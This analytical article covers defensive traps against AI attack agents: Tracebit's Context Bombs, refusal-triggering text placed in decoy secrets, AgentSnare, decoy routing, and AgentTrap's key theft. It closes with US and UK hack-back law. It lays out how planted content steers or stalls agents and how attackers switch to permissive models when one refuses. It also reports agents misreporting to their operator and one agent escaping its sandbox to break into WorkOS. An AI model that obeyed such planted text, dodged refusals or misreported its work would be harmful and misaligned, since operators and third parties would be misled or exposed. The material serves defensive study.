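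Showing that agents rarely suspect the new trap takes more testing. If none of the 15 attacks in a round produces suspicion, the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 5 percent, a defender needs 59 independent attacks with no suspicious agents. The defender would also have to repeat the test when important new models appear, even if the trap hasn't changed.

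Model fees are therefore unlikely to be the main burden. Someone still has to check that the new service is safe to run and plausible on that network, and update the list of outdated model names that the decoy rejects. They also have to rewrite any breadcrumbs that describe the old service, and these may be spread across many real machines. Tracebit already deploys and monitors ordinary canaries automatically, but placing a familiar type of decoy is easier than inventing a believable new service.

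A seller such as Thinkst could do most of this work once and send the new design to all its customers. That would keep the cost to each customer low, but one accurate description of the design would expose every device running it. Giving each customer a different version would limit the damage, though each version would need its own testing. A company that wants only an alert can probably renew its decoy less often, since even a decoy that attackers can recognise still detects any agent that connects before becoming suspicious. Renewal matters more to a defender who depends on the answers or wants to study attackers for months.

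## Can a decoy also delay or stop the attack, and how far may a defender go?

A questioning decoy delays an intruder somewhat, because each answer takes a step the agent could have used for the attack. Thinkst has asked whether such a decoy could keep an agent too busy to reach its original goal, and says it is working on this. Tracebit has already tested the idea. Even a ten-minute delay, combined with a canary's warning, could often let a slow team respond in time.

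### Nine traps in a cloud account

Tracebit tested nine Context Bombs, including Grandstanding, in an October study. It counted a run as successful if the agent completed at least one of nine objectives, which covered reading protected data, running code and gaining more privileges. Agents succeeded in 70 of 71 runs with standard canaries alone, but in only 13 of 70 with all nine Context Bombs.

One trap gives the agent encrypted material to crack in stages, and another is a recovery service so slow that the agent keeps waiting and retrying. GLM-5.3 wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere" while caught in a trap called HTTP parser pressure.

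A trap can delay an attack without preventing it. With staged encryption alone, GLM-5.3 took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective, compared with 4 minutes without it, but it reached the objective in all ten runs either way. The extra 27 minutes help only if the defender uses them to respond. Tracebit chose to feature this result from 63 model-trap pairings, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

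The effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with standard canaries and in none of 40 with all nine traps. With all nine traps, GLM-5.3 still succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10 and GPT-6 Astra in 8 of 10. The traps still hindered Astra, which completed 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. Its average run grew from 9 minutes to 81, although that includes time it spent after reaching an objective.

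An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

At GLM-5.3's 20 percent success rate, five attempts would produce at least one success about two thirds of the time, while two attempts at Astra's 80 percent rate would do so 96 percent of the time. Tracebit acknowledges that attackers can run attempts in parallel and that more capable models are harder to deceive. Astra's result may therefore be a better guide to future attackers than the overall figure.

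The traps seem most useful for delaying an attack. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs with all nine traps, including Astra's, had reached an objective, while more than half of the runs with standard canaries had.

Tracebit also promotes the traps as a way to make attacks expensive. For the six models with complete cost records, model fees per completed objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, but $31 won't deter anyone who expects to sell a company's data.

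The attacker may not be paying for the agent, either, if it runs on a hijacked model. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign, observed by Amazon, in which attackers used stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys. A trap that wastes such an agent's time adds charges to the account of the person or company whose key was stolen.

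### Warning the intruder away from real targets

One of the nine traps is a fake penetration test report that describes real targets as canaries. On its own, it cut successful runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek from 39 to 2 out of 40. Tracebit says some agents accepted the warnings and stopped early, leaving untouched some targets they could have exploited.

Many of these agents evidently believed a warning even though it came from their target and not, as in the June benchmark, from their own operator. Agents have difficulty telling real services from fake ones, as Vero and colleagues measured, and this may help explain why a document that appears to settle the question has so much influence.

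Tracebit highlights this result only for the four models that the combined traps stopped completely, so the report may do much less against Astra or Claude Opus. An engineer at the company who found the report might also believe that the machine was a decoy and leave a real weakness unrepaired. An attacker who knew the trick could use the report as a list of real targets.

### Making the model refuse

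In its July study, Tracebit tried a simpler way to stop an agent. Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so Tracebit put text likely to trigger a refusal inside a decoy secret. An agent that opened the secret set off the canary's alert, then often declined to continue. Cox reports results from 152 runs with five models.

| Outcome | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
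| Completed any route of attack | 91% | 15% |
| Gained administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |

The share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access fell from 93 percent to zero. Attackers used similar tricks first. Cox cites malware from 2025 that carried a prompt injection for any AI tool inspecting it, and strings that attackers wrote to make models refuse.

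Thinkst offers its own version of these refusal triggers but doesn't consider them a long-term solution. It thinks real attackers will almost certainly use models "unencumbered by guard rails".

Evidence from ARTEX supports this objection. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which an operator sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security tests, but attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

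The security company Check Point studied ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases exposed. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point saw safety refusals only with Claude Opus 5.5, and that the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. An FBI alert quoted by The Vanguard USA also gives a lack of "observable guardrails" as one reason DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common choice.

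But switching models takes time if a person has to notice the refusal first. In one ARTEX campaign, agents produced 400,791 messages across 292 objectives without further instructions from the operator. A refusal in a campaign like that might go unnoticed for hours, unless the harness switched models automatically. The text therefore has some value as an easy addition to a canary, but a defender shouldn't rely on it to end an attack.

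The October traps don't depend on refusals. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused or its provider blocked it, and the traps still stopped all the runs by Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Building a decoy as the agent explores

Academic researchers had already tried to stop agents with fixed traps. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) described 15 techniques for hiding real systems from agents, exposing the agents or catching them in loops. They reported protecting all 11 practice machines they tested, mostly without prompt injection.

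In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that similar traps did not lower the agents' success rate. They planted 13 traps, based on earlier work including *Cloak, Honey, Trap* and Mantis, in 15 web applications with known flaws. Four models attacked each application, with three attempts per pairing of model and application. The agents succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings, both with and without the traps.

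The agents' records help explain why. The agents ignored six of the traps because these were unrelated to what they were trying at the time. They dropped another five after one or two checks, and the remaining two didn't divert them from attacks that were already working.

Tracebit's traps are fixed too, so the two studies seem to disagree, possibly again in part because Tracebit's agents had a whole cloud account to explore, while Wang and colleagues' agents attacked one application at a time. Each team also had a reason to favour its result, since Tracebit sells fixed decoys and Wang's team was proposing an alternative.

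AgentSnare builds the decoy while the agent explores it. The web application advertises a fake maintenance login in places that attackers usually check. If the agent logs in and opens, for example, a settings file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents the contents, such as the address of an internal database and an account name. A separate program checks that these details fit what the agent has already seen, records them and handles later commands that involve them. Any changes the agent makes to files persist.

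The agents broke into none of the 60 pairings with AgentSnare in place. Cowrie, reached through the same fake login, left 19 of them open to attack. About half of the agents' tool calls went to AgentSnare's decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task relied on evidence from it. Many agents therefore reported success without touching the real target's weakness.

The result is strong for this test, but only 29 pairings were vulnerable without a defence, so AgentSnare could still fail in up to about 10 percent of such cases at 95 percent confidence. Each attempt also ended after 200 tool calls, and every call made in the decoy left one fewer for the real application. That application stays open to attack throughout, so an agent allowed more calls might eventually return to it.

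Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that actively looks for honeypots. With the defence in place, it broke into none of the 15 applications, but it had broken into only three without a defence, so the test could show only a small improvement.

### Moving the agent to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts the attacker off from the real target. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where an attacker might strike and plans fake pages and credentials. If a visitor then opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak points, a router with fixed rules sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

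| Attacker and test | Real applications compromised, no defence | With the decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the model family that the FBI says attackers use most. The zero in the second row is based on only 31 valid runs, because Roh and colleagues had to discard the others or couldn't complete them. The result on the new tasks is reassuring because none of those tasks had influenced the design.

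The defence didn't make ARTEX much worse at breaking in. Its attacks still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually identified ARTEX within half a minute, after about six requests. The defender can therefore watch a working attack and repair the flaw it uses, as long as the router recognises the visitor before the attack succeeds.

ARTEX also passed false information to its operator, reporting a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks across all the tests with decoys. In one run, it recognised a leaked administrator password as a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Some of the tests used a more elaborate version of the defence, in which a language model added new bait during the attack, but it didn't do significantly better than the fixed plan.

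Roh and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply blocking the visitor once the router had identified it, which might protect the application just as well. But an attacker moved to a copy doesn't learn that it was detected, so it has less reason to return from another address.

The experiment also didn't test whether the router could tell which requests came from the same attacker. An attacker that keeps changing addresses, like the agent that probed Perplexity, could look like a new visitor each time. Legitimate users whom the router mistook for attackers would remain in the fake application. A program that imitated ordinary browsing was never misidentified this way, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload files.

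### Reaching into the attacker's machine

The traps described so far act only on the defender's own systems. The decoy in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tries to obtain an API key, a credential for an online service, from the attacking agent's environment. Wang, Yu and Sun tested it on eight attack agents, running each agent three times with each of two models.

The decoy obtained a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8 percent). Agents broke into the real target in 38 runs (79.2 percent), compared with 46 (95.8 percent) without a defence. Two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, supplied all nine keys and accounted for six of the eight prevented break-ins. The other six agents broke in in 33 of 36 runs, compared with 35 without a defence.

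AgentTrap is therefore a weak defence against most of these agents. Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. An agent called Strix ran its tools in an isolated environment without access to the key, so it couldn't have revealed the key even if its model had complied.

A captured key also lets the defender use the account behind it, which the attacker may have stolen. The defender can report the key to the provider, which can cancel it and warn the owner. Using the key would be harder to justify, because the owner hasn't agreed to that either.

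Other projects have gone as far as getting the agent to run the defender's code. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and noted that it could give defenders access to the attacker's systems. Mantis has an active mode that leads an agent to compromise its operator's machine. Thinkst says it has examples of Agent Provocateur getting an agent to run code that gave Thinkst remote control. In December 2026, NebuSec reported 33 successes in 36 laboratory runs with a decoy called ArtexPot.

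The person running a decoy in a laboratory usually controls the attacking machine too, but on a real network that machine could belong to anyone. Pasquini, who also worked on Mantis, now warns with colleagues that such methods aren't generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

### What US and UK law says

Neither US nor UK computer-misuse law gives a private company a general right to enter a computer because someone has used it in an attack.

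The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The law covers "protected computers", which include almost any machine connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. It separately prohibits knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so code that deletes an attacker's files or shuts down their agent could count as damage.

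The Act exempts lawfully authorized investigations and protective work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no equivalent exemption for a company defending itself. Members of Congress proposed a limited one, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill became law.

In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so a defender who doesn't know which machine the agent was using can still commit the offence. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will impair it.

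Under the UK Act, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. A defender would therefore struggle to argue that nobody broke in because the agent chose to run the code. An agent that has been tricked is a doubtful source of consent, and if its operator has hijacked the machine, the operator can't give valid consent either.

Even an ordinary question may come close to this boundary. When a decoy asks for a username, the agent may run a command to find it, so the decoy has arguably caused a computer to perform a function to obtain data. The company can authorise that access if the agent is running on its own server, but the position is less clear if the harness is on someone else's computer. A question about the agent's task is safer because the agent can answer from its context without searching the machine, while a request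 for a file or a key is riskier.

### When the machine belongs to another victim

The defender often can't tell whose machine will run code meant to disable an attacking agent. Both the server that relays the agent's traffic and the machine that runs its harness could belong to people who know nothing about the attack. If attackers ran their agent from a hijacked hospital server, that code could disrupt the hospital.

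The machine running the agent may also belong to someone who didn't intend an attack. Help Net Security reports that a security researcher was testing ARTEX on benchmark tasks when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS. A decoy that ran code on the agent's machine could have given WorkOS access to the researcher's computer, including any other companies' data stored there.

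WorkOS could have blocked the agent from its own systems without taking that risk.
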